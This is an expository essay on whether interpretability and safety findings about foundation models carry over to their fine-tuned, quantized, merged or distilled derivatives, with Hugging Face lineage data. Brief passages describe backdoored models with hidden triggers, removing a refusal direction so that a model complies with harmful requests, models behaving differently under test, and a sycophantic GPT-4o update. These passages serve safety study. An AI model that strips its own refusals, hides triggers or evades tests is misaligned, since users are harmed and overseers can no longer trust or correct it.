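# Does understanding a few foundation models cover the many systems built on them?

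## Foundation models, their derivatives, and what it means to understand one

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains on broad data and other people adapt for many uses. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma are examples with published weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. Anyone with suitable hardware can download such weights, train them further, compress them or build software around them. A derivative is a model or system made from an existing model by changing its weights, numerical precision, prompt or surrounding software. Its parent is the model whose weights it starts from, which may itself be a derivative. A lineage is the record of which model came from which.

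Interpretability is the study of what happens inside these networks, and it is too slow and expensive to repeat for every system. If findings about a parent model also hold for its derivatives, a few thorough studies could cover a very large number of systems. Otherwise, each derivative needs its own study. Whether a finding carries over depends largely on how the derivative was made and what kind of finding it is.

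### How a base model becomes a derivative

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer splits a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. This produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since either could follow in a document.

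Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it on example conversations, and then usually on human or automated judgements of which of two answers is better. This instruction training changes nearly every weight, though typically by little. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared eight base models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 2 of the 339 weight arrays stayed byte-identical, and in Llama-3.1-8B none of the 291 did. But the average relative distance (the length of the change divided by the length of the original weights) ranged from 0.6% for Mistral-7B-v0.3 to 15.6% for Llama-3.2-1B. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction, was about 0.99 or higher in all eight pairs. Models with separate origins, by contrast, score near zero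 on two of the weight-similarity measures in *Who Built This Model?* (2026).

Models with similar weights can behave differently. Hermes 3.1 and Llama 3.1-70B started from the same pretrained weights but were then trained differently, and *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.05 between their preferences over fifteen outcomes. Llama's preferences correlated much more strongly with those of DeepSeek (0.60), with which it shares no weights. This is one pair of related models and a short list of outcomes, so it is weak evidence by itself.

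Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on narrower data, such as legal contracts or a company's support conversations. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), fine-tuning moved the weights of an encoder built for one-pass decisions by 6.34, or about 0.4% of their total length of 1427.2. Continued pretraining, which uses a large specialised corpus, moves a model's weights much further. Wang compared the coding and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5 with their base models and found cosine similarities between 0.53 and 0.75, with relative distances of 30% or more.

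An adapter avoids touching the parent's weights. In the most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the trainer freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has sixteen columns and $A$ has sixteen rows, the adapter for that matrix holds about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The changes from full fine-tuning are harder to reduce to this form. When Wang tried to rewrite the changes from full instruction training as thin matrices at 95% fidelity, the rewritten version took more storage than the original in all but one of 88 blocks. Adapters can also be distributed in more than one form. *Pramana* (2026), a model for reasoning in the style of an Indian school of logic, was published both as a small adapter file to load beside the parent and as a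 standalone model with the adapter merged into the weights, then compressed to 4 bits.

That compression is quantization, which stores weights at lower numerical precision and involves no training. Software rounds each weight to the nearest of a few allowed values (sixteen at 4 bits), so almost every weight shifts slightly. A model of 7 billion parameters shrinks from about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits to about 3.5 gigabytes at 4. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that quantized language models are common on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises publishers to offer them for users with limited computing power.

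Merging combines the weights of several models with a common ancestor into one model. The simplest merge is a weighted average. *Soro* (2026) builds a Tajik chatbot by continuing a model's pretraining, training it on instructions, and then averaging the result with Google's Gemma 3 chat model. A mix of about 80% Soro and 20% Gemma scored best on the paper's Tajik tests. Other merges involve no averaging. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026), for example, stacks layers from a base model and its chat version into one network. How far a merge moves the weights depends on the proportions and on how far apart the original models' weights were.

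Common ancestry makes averaging two models plausible, but in Wang's data it was not always enough. For four of five base and chat pairs, every blend along the straight line between the two predicted ordinary text at least as well as the chat model did. Llama-3.2-1B was the exception. Blends of a Qwen2.5 base model with its coding or mathematics version failed badly, with a prediction error 6.7 to 7.8 nats (natural-log units) higher at the worst point. An increase of 6.7 nats means that the right next token typically received less than one eight-hundredth of its former probability.

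Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher. Training updates the student's weights in the usual way, without copying any from the teacher. The two networks can differ in size and design, and then the distance between their weights can't be measured. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B derives from two model families, since its starting weights came from Qwen and its teacher was DeepSeek's R1.

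Prompting and scaffolding do not change a model's weights. A system prompt is a block of standing instructions that an operator can place before the user's input. A scaffold is the software around a model, such as tools it can call, memory, document retrieval, and loops that feed its output back to it. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) points out that in many applications developers combine these methods with training, starting from an instruction-tuned model and adding fine-tuning, retrieval or both.

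In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), annotators labelled a model as derived only if it took another model's weights and then went through more training, quantization or merging. This rule excludes a distilled student model with fresh weights and a chatbot that wraps a long prompt around an unchanged model. It suits a census of published weights, but it is too narrow for deciding which systems a study of the parent model covers, because a prompt or a teacher model can change what a system does without appearing in its lineage.

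The term "base model" is also ambiguous. In research it usually means the pretrained model before any chat training, but on model hubs it often means the parent, the model another was built from. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* page describes a "base_model" field for recording the parent of a fine-tune, adapter, quantized version or merge, and its example is zephyr-7b-beta, a chat model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) also uses the term loosely, listing the distilled DeepSeek model among its four "bases". Chat-trained parents are not rare. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) found that, among 143 models in the Qwen 2.5-7B family, the Instruct version had the most lineage links. So a typical descendant may be two or more stages of training away from the pretrained Qwen model that a study examined.

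### What researchers look for inside a model

When a language model processes a token, each layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the token's activation at that layer. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input, so a researcher can examine the total after any layer.

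Single numbers in the list are hard to interpret because one number may rise for several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that stand for a recognisable concept. Each direction is a particular pattern across many numbers. Definitions of a feature differ somewhat. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) requires only that a feature's value follow the presence or absence of a single concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also requires the feature to be causally relevant to what the model does with the concept. The stricter standard matters for derivatives because, after fine-tuning, a direction could still track a concept that the rest of the network no longer uses.

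The best-known instrument for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network trained on the activations of the first. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application to language models, including one with only 70 million parameters. With the encoder and decoder in the form that *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives, and the leftover written out, an activation $x$ splits up as

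$$x = \underbrace{W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}}_{\text{reconstruction } \hat{x}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon(x)}_{\text{error}}, \qquad f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The encoder, on the right, turns the activation into a much longer list $f(x)$ of feature strengths; $\sigma$ is a simple function that typically sets negative values to zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results up. The columns together make up the dictionary. Training minimises

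$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises large feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. A handful of active features then has to account for each activation, and a researcher can guess what a feature stands for by reading the texts on which it is strongest. Whatever the dictionary misses ends up in $\varepsilon(x)$. (A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two or more models at once, to give them a shared dictionary.)

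A dictionary lists parts, while a circuit is the set of components and connections that together carry out a task. The standard example is a pair of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. One head records, for each token, which token came just before it. The other uses that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it then. If "Dursley" came after "Mr" earlier in a passage, the pair makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mr" appears.

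A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a case from 2024 involving a model trained to have a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. Researchers took the average activation on short dialogues in which the assistant confirms that it is doing something dangerous, subtracted the average for dialogues in which it denies this, and used the difference as a detector. The detector separated triggered from untriggered prompts with a score (AUROC) above 99%, where 50% is chance, although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it, because later layers may ignore what the probe picks up.

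To test for use, researchers intervene. In steering, they take a direction $v$, scale it by a strength $\alpha$, and add it to the activation while the model is running:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

Refusal is the usual example. The difference between a chat model's average activations on requests it refuses and on matched requests it answers gives a candidate "refusal direction". If adding this direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones, the direction has a causal role in refusal. Barez and colleagues caution that a single intervention can disturb several features at once, and that a direction that works on one dataset or model may fail on another.

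### Tools, explanations and safety findings

This kind of research produces three sorts of result, which are easy to confuse because the word "understanding" can cover them all. Tools include dictionaries, probes and steering directions. Explanations are accounts of how a model produces a behaviour, for example that refusal in a certain model depends on a certain direction. Safety findings are conclusions that a hazard is absent, for example that the model has no hidden trigger or that it reliably refuses requests for help with fraud.

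Suppose a phone company wants a customer-service assistant. It downloads an open-weight chat model. Researchers have already published a dictionary for this model, and its developer tested it thoroughly for harmful answers. The company trains an adapter on old support conversations, writes a system prompt, and connects the model to its billing records.

The dictionary may well still work on the assistant. The assistant's activations have the same length as the parent's, and if its weights have moved as little as in the cases above, an engineer can run the new activations through the old dictionary and measure the error. If the error is close to the parent's, the dictionary still accounts for most of what is in the activations. This check is important because Barez and colleagues warn that a probe or an SAE trained at one checkpoint (a saved state of a model in training) degrades at another.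 But they also describe researchers who trained a dictionary on a base model alone, ran that model and a fine-tuned version on the same prompts, and used the features that were stronger in the fine-tuned version to locate the source of its misaligned behaviour, which the base model did not show.

The developer's safety test results can stop being accurate once a model is fine-tuned. *SafeGene* (2026) fine-tuned chat models from five families on four ordinary tasks, on which they reached 90% accuracy. Across three safety benchmarks, the average attack success rate rose from 32.21% to 39.91%. The rise is moderate, and the starting point was already poor. The exact figures are also uncertain, because *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* reports that even a minor change to the temperature setting (how much randomness goes into the choice of words) can shift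 safety scores substantially. Even so, the parent's figure was no longer right for the derivatives. The phone company has also added hazards that no test of the parent could have included, such as a caller who talks the assistant into reading out someone else's bill.

Safety findings are fragile because they are claims that something is absent. One bad answer to an unusual request is enough to refute them, whereas a dictionary can be a little worse everywhere and still be useful. Many safety findings were already limited for the original model. Barez and colleagues note that when researchers report finding no circuit for deception, the circuit may lie in the part of the computation they did not examine. That part remains unexamined in a derivative, along with whatever the derivative's own training changed. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation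 Models* (2026) proposes a template for safety documentation in which developers would state that safety properties "do not automatically transfer" to derivative models. The template would also require new evaluations after distillation, merging or alignment retraining.

It is harder to tell whether explanations carry over. Barez and colleagues report that the components carrying out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm itself persists, so an explanation may still describe the algorithm correctly but be wrong about which components carry it out. An explanation may also stay correct in every detail and give no assurance that the system is safe. In the phone company's assistant, refusal could still depend on exactly the direction that researchers found in the parent, but the adapter could have weakened that direction on requests the assistant should refuse. The engineer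 can check by repeating the steering experiment on the assistant and measuring how strongly the direction responds to a set of such requests.

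## Three answers to the question

The phone company's engineer has to decide how much checking to do. She could rely on published research about the parent model, compare the assistant with its parent and examine only the differences, or study the assistant from the start as a new system. Researchers have defended each option, though few have defended only one, and a 2021 report contains arguments both for relying on research about the parent and for starting afresh.

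### Study the shared model

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for an unfinished model that many other systems are built on. It describes the history of machine learning as one of growing homogenization, which means that more and more applications share the same parts. In the 1990s applications began to share learning algorithms, although experts still designed the inputs for each difficult task by hand. After about 2010 they began to share network designs as well, and with foundation models they share the trained network itself. By 2021 nearly all leading language systems were adapted from a few models, such as BERT and T5.

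Work on a shared model is more valuable because an improvement or a defect in it can reach every system built on it. Bommasani and colleagues write that all adapted models "blindly" inherit any flaw. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), a study of whether shared data and models make many systems fail the same people, is more careful. It warns of failures across a whole field if the biases of one or a few models show up pervasively in the systems built on them. The condition matters because adaptation might remove or hide a flaw.

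Bommasani and colleagues reason about harm in a similar way. They separate intrinsic biases, which are properties of the foundation model, from extrinsic harms, which people suffer in a particular application. If a shared speech model transcribes African American English badly, a researcher can measure that weakness in the model itself, but the harm depends on where the model is used. The errors are an annoyance in a voice assistant but could do serious damage in a job interview or a court transcript. Bommasani and colleagues still expect the foundation model's intrinsic properties to determine much of the harm, because the model supplies most of a system's abilities and adaptation usually changes it little.

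*Picking on the Same Person* points out that developers have to reuse foundation models to recover the expense of training them, and the same reasoning applies to the tools for studying them. According to Barez and colleagues, training cross-layer transcoders (learned dictionaries that also model how features at one layer affect later layers) on a model with 9 billion parameters can already take thousands of GPU-hours. If one set took 2,000 GPU-hours, training a separate set for each of a thousand fine-tunes would take two million. A single set that worked tolerably well on all of them would avoid nearly all of that computation.

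This assumes that adaptation is light. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *LIMA*, calling it the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. "Alignment" here means training a model to follow instructions and suit its users, which is narrower than the sense common in AI safety.

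If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model, on 1,000 prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and added 250 others, most of which they wrote themselves. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. The figure was 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA could also hold a conversation, although its training data contained no dialogues.

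LIMA's safety results were weaker. Only 13 of its training examples showed the model declining a harmful request. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when that intent was implicit. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a model can learn to be helpful from few examples and still refuse unreliably, which makes it harder to extend the argument from capabilities to safety.

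Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give the hypothesis a more exact form. They ask how much information someone must add to a pretrained model to make it good at a task. Let $T$ be the task, $\delta$ the score to reach and $\theta$ the model's weights. The complexity of the task, given the model, is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the score when it can use the model:

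$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program's length includes any prompt, training examples or adapter weights it carries, but not the model or standard software libraries. The hypothesis is then that many hard tasks have short programs once the program can use a pretrained model. No one can compute the shortest length exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs and measured their lengths, which are upper bounds on the shortest length.

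Before adaptation, none of the three pretrained models solved more than 30% of a set of grade-school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much as ninety words of plain text, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. The shortest useful programs were compressed prompts, while small compressed training sets did best at middle lengths and adapters did best at the longest. So the hypothesis covers several ways people make derivatives and allows a direct comparison of how much each adds.

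Critics had objected that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training than the hypothesis seems to allow. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer by making the target score part of the definition, since a model may need little information to become good at a task and far more to become as good as it can be. In an extreme case from their results, the pretrained checkpoint of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best maths score, roughly the size of all its weights at 16 bits. After the developer's instruction training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made hardly any difference. That training had included data from the same maths benchmark, which could explain part of the drop in the program size needed.

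*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) makes a different objection. Earlier studies showed that light methods can align a model to some degree, but did not show how much of alignment is superficial. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, the paper's test was to retrain only a model's output layer, which was not enough for good performance on reasoning tasks. They reply that this method produces programs that are neither short nor accurate, and that there is no reason to count only what an output layer can reach as superficial. Their reply seems fair for task scores. For interpretability, though, it matters a good deal whether an adaptation works through the output layer or changes the computation in the middle of the network, and program length does not distinguish between the two.

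The hypothesis most strongly supports studying a shared model's capabilities. If nearly everything a derivative knows was already in the base model, a thorough study of the base should reveal what its derivatives could do. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest measuring how much easier the release of a model's weights makes an unsafe task, though they admit that part of the calculation, the shortest program that does the task without the model, is hard to estimate. But a small amount of added information can still greatly change what a system does. For example, an instruction to answer every request without exception would fit in a few dozen bytes.

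### Study the shared model, then the changes

In *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a post from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken compare auditing a new AI model to reviewing an update to a large program. Instead of auditing a million lines from scratch, a programmer uses a "diff" tool to list the differences between the old version and the new, then reads only the 50 lines that changed. Model diffing, the search for what differs inside or between two models, would let an auditor do the same with a neural network.

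Their other analogy is an encyclopedia. An editor who trusts this year's edition can check next year's by reading only the new entries, because any errors must be there. They recommend comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version when the new model is "a modified version of a trusted previous one".

Part of the argument is that benchmarks are unlikely to catch problems nobody expected, because people write them for risks they have already thought of. An auditor comparing two models does not need to know in advance what to look for. The post gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with and flatter its users. Jiralerspong and Bricken think a comparison with the previous version might have shown the change before release, but they did not test this.

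With this approach, the phone company's engineer can reuse the published work on the parent model and spend the rest of her effort on how fine-tuning on support conversations changed the company's model. She doesn't have to repeat work that still holds, or assume that fine-tuning was harmless, as she would if she relied on the parent's results alone.

The analogy is inexact, however, because a software diff lists every changed line and most lines stay the same, while Wang's measurements of weights showed that instruction training slightly changes nearly every array of numbers in a model. With no short list of changes to read, researchers have to look for differences in features or behaviour, and the tools for doing so also produce long lists. Anthropic acknowledges that one comparison can turn up thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may matter for safety. It describes the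 method as a screening tool meant to miss little, even if it produces many false leads, and says that its researchers have not yet applied it to frontier models.

Unchanged parts of a system can also start to behave differently. In a program, a one-line edit that skips a password check changes what the rest of the code allows. A good reviewer notices this because she can read how the line fits in. In a neural network, a small change to one feature may affect how later layers use many existing features, and there is no documentation to consult.

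The experiments in the post are only indirectly relevant to derivatives, because they address the harder problem of comparing models from different companies with different architectures, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken point to earlier research that used comparisons to study chat behaviour and find hidden backdoors. The case for reviewing changes also depends on the parent being trustworthy, because a flaw it shares with the derivative will not appear in a list of differences.

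### Study each deployed system

The argument for starting afresh also appears in the report by Bommasani and colleagues, in its discussion of interpretability. They describe the "one model–many models" nature of foundation models, which may use a limited set of general mechanisms for all their tasks or may be closer to large collections of independent experts. They doubt, for example, that the parameters GPT-3 uses for arithmetic have much to do with those it uses to translate English into French. If they are right, a researcher who could explain the model's arithmetic would still know little about how it translates.

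The same uncertainty applies to adaptations. If adaptations share mechanisms, Bommasani and colleagues write, understanding foundation models may be tractable, because researchers could describe those mechanisms and how they relate. If not, researchers have to analyse each adaptation separately, with "profound uncertainty about the nature of any new adaptation". Bommasani and colleagues took no side in 2021 because nobody knew how much adaptations had in common.

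GPT-3's accuracy at judging whether a film review was favourable changed with the wording of the prompt, even between two phrasings that seem to ask for the same thing, though the weights were identical. It was unclear whether the prompts set off different mechanisms or the same mechanism with different inputs, but an auditor who had tested one prompt could not assume that her result held for the other.

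Barez and colleagues make a separate argument about models that developers keep updating after deployment. An evaluation describes an earlier version of the model, and its guarantees weaken as the weights change. The mechanism behind a behaviour may also change while the measured behaviour stays the same. They were writing about updates to deployed models, but much the same applies when a company fine-tunes a downloaded model. A published explanation describes the weights before fine-tuning, so it may no longer be accurate even if the fine-tuned model passes all the old tests.

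Tools can stop working without anyone noticing. Barez and colleagues point out that a steering vector raises no error when it loses its effect, and that a monitor built on dictionary features may miss dangerous activations if the features no longer track their concepts. The risk is greater in deployment, where users write in slang and several languages, and some try to break the system. Researchers may not have tested the parent model under any of these conditions.

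Bommasani and colleagues find it easier to reason about harm from a specific system with specific users than from a foundation model that people could adapt in countless ways. They call for much more rigorous testing of deployed models than of research models. They also argue that someone has to observe the applications built on a foundation model to find out whether a fix to that model reduced harm. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to study only the foundation model.

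Studying each system has the best chance of catching hazards that arise in one deployment, such as the phone company's risk of leaking bills, but it is also the most expensive approach. Few companies with a customer-service chatbot will use thousands of GPU-hours to build tools for it, so in practice they usually run behavioural tests. These are cheap and fast but can miss a hidden trigger or a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Barez and colleagues would let developers deploy most AI services that meet rigorously defined practical thresholds, without requiring a full internal study of every system, and would treat high-stakes uses more strictly.

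### The shared models are only partly understood

Each of these positions depends on researchers understanding at least one model well, which they can currently do only in part. Barez and colleagues conclude that current methods leave many behaviours unexplained, generalise poorly to unfamiliar inputs and are hard to scale to frontier models. They add that many studies make the "largely untested" assumption that understanding a model makes it safer.

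Even small networks can be hard to explain. Barez and colleagues describe research on neural networks trained on group operations, algebraic rules such as combining two rotations into one. A 2023 analysis explained the algorithm the networks had learned. In 2024 other researchers argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025 a third group showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader one that covered them. If researchers needed three attempts at a problem this narrow, an explanation of how a chat model with billions of parameters refuses requests probably also leaves something out.

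Results from dictionaries need similar care, because a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations accurately without computing them the way the model does. Barez and colleagues report that many extracted features may be non-causal or illusory. The tools also need to be compared with simpler methods. When researchers gave AI agents activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations in plain language, the oracles did not clearly help the agents explain model behaviour.

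Partial understanding of the parent model causes a different problem for each approach. Someone who relies on the parent will carry any gap in its explanation over to every derivative. Someone who reviews changes has a weak baseline, since a comparison with a poorly understood parent can show that two models differ without showing whether either is safe. Someone who studies each system separately has the same imperfect tools, probably with less money and fewer specialists. Partial understanding therefore lowers the confidence that any of the three can give, and doesn't by itself favour separate studies.

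Partial tools can still be useful without a complete explanation. The probe in the previous section's example detected a hidden trigger without a full account of the harmful behaviour. Barez and colleagues also describe PISCES, a method that uses a sparse autoencoder to remove a concept from a model. It finds the dictionary features associated with the concept, locates the weight vectors that activate them most strongly, and rewrites those vectors to make the features' strengths negative. The model's accuracy on the targeted concept fell to nearly chance, while its general abilities remained. Certain prompts may still bring out some of the removed capability, but the method may be useful to a developer who wants to remove knowledge of toxins from a model.

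Reuse makes the reply stronger. A dictionary might not be worth paying to train for a single chatbot, but it might be worth running on that chatbot once someone else has paid for the training. Barez and colleagues think that partial understanding, together with strong behavioural safeguards, may already be enough for general AI services. They also want researchers to state how much they examined, for example by reporting that they found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores (estimates of how much each contributes to an output). People working on derivatives could then see which parts of the parent model nobody had checked.

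### Where the answers part

The usefulness of studying shared models depends first on how few there are and whether people can tell which one a given system came from. If most systems descend from a handful of known parents, a few good studies could apply to many systems. They would apply to fewer if there were many parents, or if lineage records were missing or wrong. It also matters whether separately trained parents are similar inside. If Llama and Qwen learned similar features and circuits, work on one could help with the other, and even a large number of parents would be manageable.

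The answer also depends on what fine-tuning does to a model. Relying on the parent model's dictionaries and explanations makes sense only if its features and mechanisms survive. If some do not, an auditor can still review the changes, provided she can predict them from the training data or find them by comparing the two models. If neither method works reliably, analyzing the fine-tuned model from scratch looks more sensible, even if it takes more work.

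Finally, some of a system's behaviour depends on things outside the weights, including the prompt, the documents it retrieves, the tools it can use and the people it talks to. Someone who studies the whole deployed system can take these into account. In the phone company's case, an engineer could understand the parent and the adapter perfectly and still overlook the billing records.

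## How many derivatives exist and whether their parents are known

Hugging Face has the largest public record of which models were built from which others. Publishers can name a model's parent in its metadata. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the metadata of all 1.86 million models on the site and used the declared parents to build family trees.

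### Family trees and model cards

One tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 language model and contains 146 derivatives. Eighteen come directly from IBM's release, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have derivatives of their own. The tree has five generations, and a few other trees on the site have nearly forty.

Most fine-tunes are one step below the top of their tree. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child, and 40,922 chains from a grandparent through a parent to a child. Each model in these trees has one parent, so each chain ends in a different grandchild. About 21% of the fine-tunes therefore have a recorded grandparent, and the parent of the other 79% is the model at the top of the tree.

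About 67% of the models had a model card, a page where the publisher describes a model's training, uses and risks. Models with declared relatives nearly always have a card, though it may be only a few characters long, so most models without a card have no declared relatives. For those models, an auditor may have neither a description nor a parent to start from. On average, a parent's card is about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivatives have cards with wording such as "automatically generated", probably because fine-tuning software wrote them.

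Laufer and colleagues also measured how alike related models are by comparing the word counts in their metadata, with rarer words given more weight. Models from the same family were more alike than random pairs, but two fine-tunes of one parent were more like each other than either was like the parent. If the changes were random, each fine-tune would be closer to its parent than to its siblings, so publishers must tend to make the same changes. For example, derivatives usually list fewer languages than their parents, and often only English.

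This resemblance is in the metadata, and a separate comparison of the card text showed the same pattern. Laufer and colleagues did not compare weights or activations, so their result does not justify applying a finding about one fine-tune to its sibling.

Licence changes suggest that information is not reliably passed from parent models to their derivatives. In about 15% of 320,065 recorded parent–child links, the child's licence differed from the parent's. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on the agreement, yet publishers who changed it mostly switched to the Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, which have no such requirement. If publishers drop terms they are legally required to pass on, auditors probably can't rely on them to repeat a warning about the parent's safety.

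### How many models account for most downloads

Most models on Hugging Face have few users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* used the site's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day. Of 1.88 million models, 851,000 had at least 200 downloads, and these had 97.6% of all downloads. For closer study, the researchers selected the 2,875 models that were among the 200 most downloaded in at least one of 265 weeks. These had 49.6% of downloads.

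Covering about half of all downloads would therefore require studying at most 0.15% of the models. The true share is probably smaller, because the researchers picked models by weekly rank, and picking them by total downloads could only shorten the list. Some of the most downloaded models are also repackaged copies of others, such as a 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

Even so, 2,875 models are a lot to interpret. At the 2,000 GPU-hours assumed earlier for one set of dictionaries, they would take 5.75 million GPU-hours, though most of them are small and would take less. Covering half of downloads also would not mean covering half of chatbots. Text generators received only about 20% of downloads in 2025, and the most downloaded models of all time include an image detector and BERT, a 2018 model that people use mainly to classify and search text.

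Downloads are also a poor measure of use. vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads a small Meta model called OPT-125M every time its automated tests run, though few people otherwise use that model. To reduce this distortion, *Economies of Open Intelligence* bases many of its rankings only on downloads within a year of a model's release. This doesn't correct for undercounting, as when a company downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers. Downloads also don't reflect what is at stake, since a medical chatbot with forty downloads may deserve more scrutiny than a popular image filter.

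In the same logs, 79.3% of downloads in 2022 went to models whose publishers disclosed training data that others could obtain. By 2025 the share had fallen to 39%. Some of the fall may be due to a shift in downloads from older text classifiers towards generative models, but whatever the cause, auditors can less often use training data to predict a derivative's behaviour.

### The 2026 counts

Hugging Face published new figures on 14 August 2026, which The AI Wire summarized in a news digest, *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). According to the digest, the site had 2.96 million public models, and 1.5% of them had 99.2% of all downloads. The 1.5% is about 44,000 models. The digest also reports that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, which leaves about 426,000 with at least 200. A year earlier, *Economies of Open Intelligence* had found 851,000 with at least 200. The two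 analyses must count or filter downloads differently, so the concentration of downloads in a small share of models is better established than the number of models with few downloads.

Constellation Research, a technology analyst firm, quotes the report's counts by family. Alibaba's Qwen models had 151,448 derivatives on the site, 2.6 times as many as all of Meta's models (about 58,000) and 4.7 times as many as Llama (about 32,000). Google's models had 82,506. In the first seven months of 2026, Qwen gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day, or roughly 6,000 a month.

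Together, derivatives of Qwen, Google and Meta models make up about a tenth of public models. The rest includes speech and image models, models from other developers, and an unknown number of derivatives with no declared parent. Derivatives that people use at least a little are more concentrated among a few developers. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from the open-models newsletter Interconnects, counted only derivatives with more than five downloads and found that during 2025 they were concentrated on models from Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Google and DeepSeek, even though many more organisations were releasing open models. So the premise that many derivatives are built on models from a few developers holds up fairly well for language models.

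Many people get their copy of a model from an intermediary. The third-largest source of derivatives in the Hugging Face report is Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in quantized and ready-to-train versions. The AI Wire reports that Qwen published only 54 of the 28,531 conversions of its models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. A model that lists an Unsloth version as its parent may therefore be an indirect derivative of a Qwen model.

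### Derivatives that public records miss

Fortune (2026) reports Alibaba's claim that Qwen has more than 300,000 derivatives. CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council, repeats this number and gives 151,448 for Hugging Face alone. Alibaba has a commercial interest in a high number and may define a derivative more loosely than Hugging Face does. But if the two figures are comparable, Hugging Face has only about half of the derivatives Alibaba knows of.

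Neither figure is likely to include much private work. If the phone company trains an adapter on its support conversations and keeps it on its own servers, no one outside the company can count it. The same is true of fine-tuning through an API, where the provider trains a version of its model on examples the customer uploads. The customer sends requests to that version but may never hold the weights. When the provider's model is closed, outside researchers can't study the parent either.

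Public derivatives can also lack a recorded parent. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) found that about 60% of the vision-language models in a July 2025 snapshot of the site had no recorded parent. These models take images and text as input. Some developers train them from scratch, but many build them around an existing language model. Yet only 50 of the 22,928 recorded fine-tunes of text-generation models were vision-language models. Many of the vision-language models with no recorded parent therefore probably contain a known language model that their publishers did not name.

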